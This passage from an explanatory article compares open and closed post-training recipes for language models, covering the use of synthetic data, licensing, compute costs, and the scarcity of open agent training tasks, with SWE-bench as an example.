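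| Released | Labeling instructions and sample outputs | Weights, data, code and recipe for post-training | Everything from pretraining onward | Recipe, results at each stage and a list of public datasets |

All of these recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning and end with some form of reinforcement learning. In the open recipes, however, language models instead of contractors wrote most of the responses, and models or programs did most of the judging. Human preferences now affect the data mostly indirectly, by shaping the models that write and judge it.

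The purpose of training after supervised fine-tuning has changed too. InstructGPT used reinforcement learning to produce answers that labelers preferred, and its developers tried to prevent losses on standard tests. In Rufus-Air, the first six of the seven stages after supervised fine-tuning are meant to improve skills that such tests measure, and the last is meant to improve general quality.

### Dependence on other companies' models

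Open recipes need capable models to write their responses, and companies usually supply these models. Tülu 3 relied on GPT-4o, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python programs. Another model could easily replace GPT-4o as a judge. In a test with 10,000 prompts, DPO averaged 57.3 with GPT-4o's judgments and 57.2 with those of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weights model.

Rufus-Air's demonstrations came largely from open-weights models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. This reduces the risk of breaking a company's terms of use, the issue in the dispute over distillation, but doesn't remove legal uncertainty. One of the 17 datasets is licensed only for non-commercial use, and another derives from ShareGPT, which Tülu 3 had rejected.

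Relying on a borrowed model can also limit a student model, making it easier to catch up with existing models than to surpass them. In the reasoning and coding stages, Amazon's team kept a problem only if GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, solved it at least once. This filter removed faulty problems, but also any that were too hard for GPT-OSS-120B.

### Computing power

Alpaca's fine-tuning cost less than $100. For Tülu 3 70B, the final supervised and DPO runs took about 4,400 GPU hours, or roughly $9,000 at $2 an hour. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B cost $2.75 million at the same hourly price, using 1,024 GPUs for 56 days. Post-training took about nine of those days, or 16 percent, including repeated runs to find good settings. OpenAI put the share for InstructGPT at less than 2 percent. Neither figure covers the research that led to the recipe.

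Rufus-Air's supervised stage took about 160,000 GPU hours. Much of that brought no benefit, because test scores stopped improving during the first of three passes through the data. The team continued from a version saved about halfway through. In reinforcement learning for agents, the coding stage needed an isolated virtual computer for every attempt. Maintaining the service that provides these machines costs about $10,000 a month.

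### The shortage of open training tasks

Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that open developers lack suitable raw material for posttraining. Pretraining uses documents, which people had already put on the web in enormous numbers for other reasons. Training an agent requires tasks that it can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point. Each task needs an environment, tools, a clear goal and a way to grade the result, and people rarely record all of these when they do their work.

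Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions of their code, write down what they want to change, and write tests. Even there, few records turn into usable tasks. Hall illustrates this with SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks based on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code:

1. The creators collected a little over 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects.
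2. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a description of a problem, and changed a test.
3. About 80 percent of these failed to run properly or had other faults, which left 2,294 tasks.
4. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.
5. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were also broken.

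If the same proportions held for all 2,294 tasks, about 560 would be sound, or one for every 160 pull requests. Hall concludes that making such tasks is more like manufacturing than data cleaning.

SWE-bench is a test, however, and a test needs stricter standards than training data. Developers can drop training tasks that no model solves, which removes many of the broken ones. They can also generate tasks. For its general agent stage, Amazon's team used a public collection of 10,000 tasks in 1,000 artificial environments, but only about 2,000 were solvable and suitably difficult. For web search, the team kept about 2,200 of 36,614 questions. Developers have to filter tasks again as models improve, because tasks that were useful for one model become too easy for the next.

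Hall's argument is strongest for work outside software, where a program can rarely recreate the situation or judge the outcome. In software, computing power can be the tighter limit. Amazon's coding agent training stage used about 4,000 public tasks and ended when its computing budget ran out, leaving about 10,000 more tasks unused.
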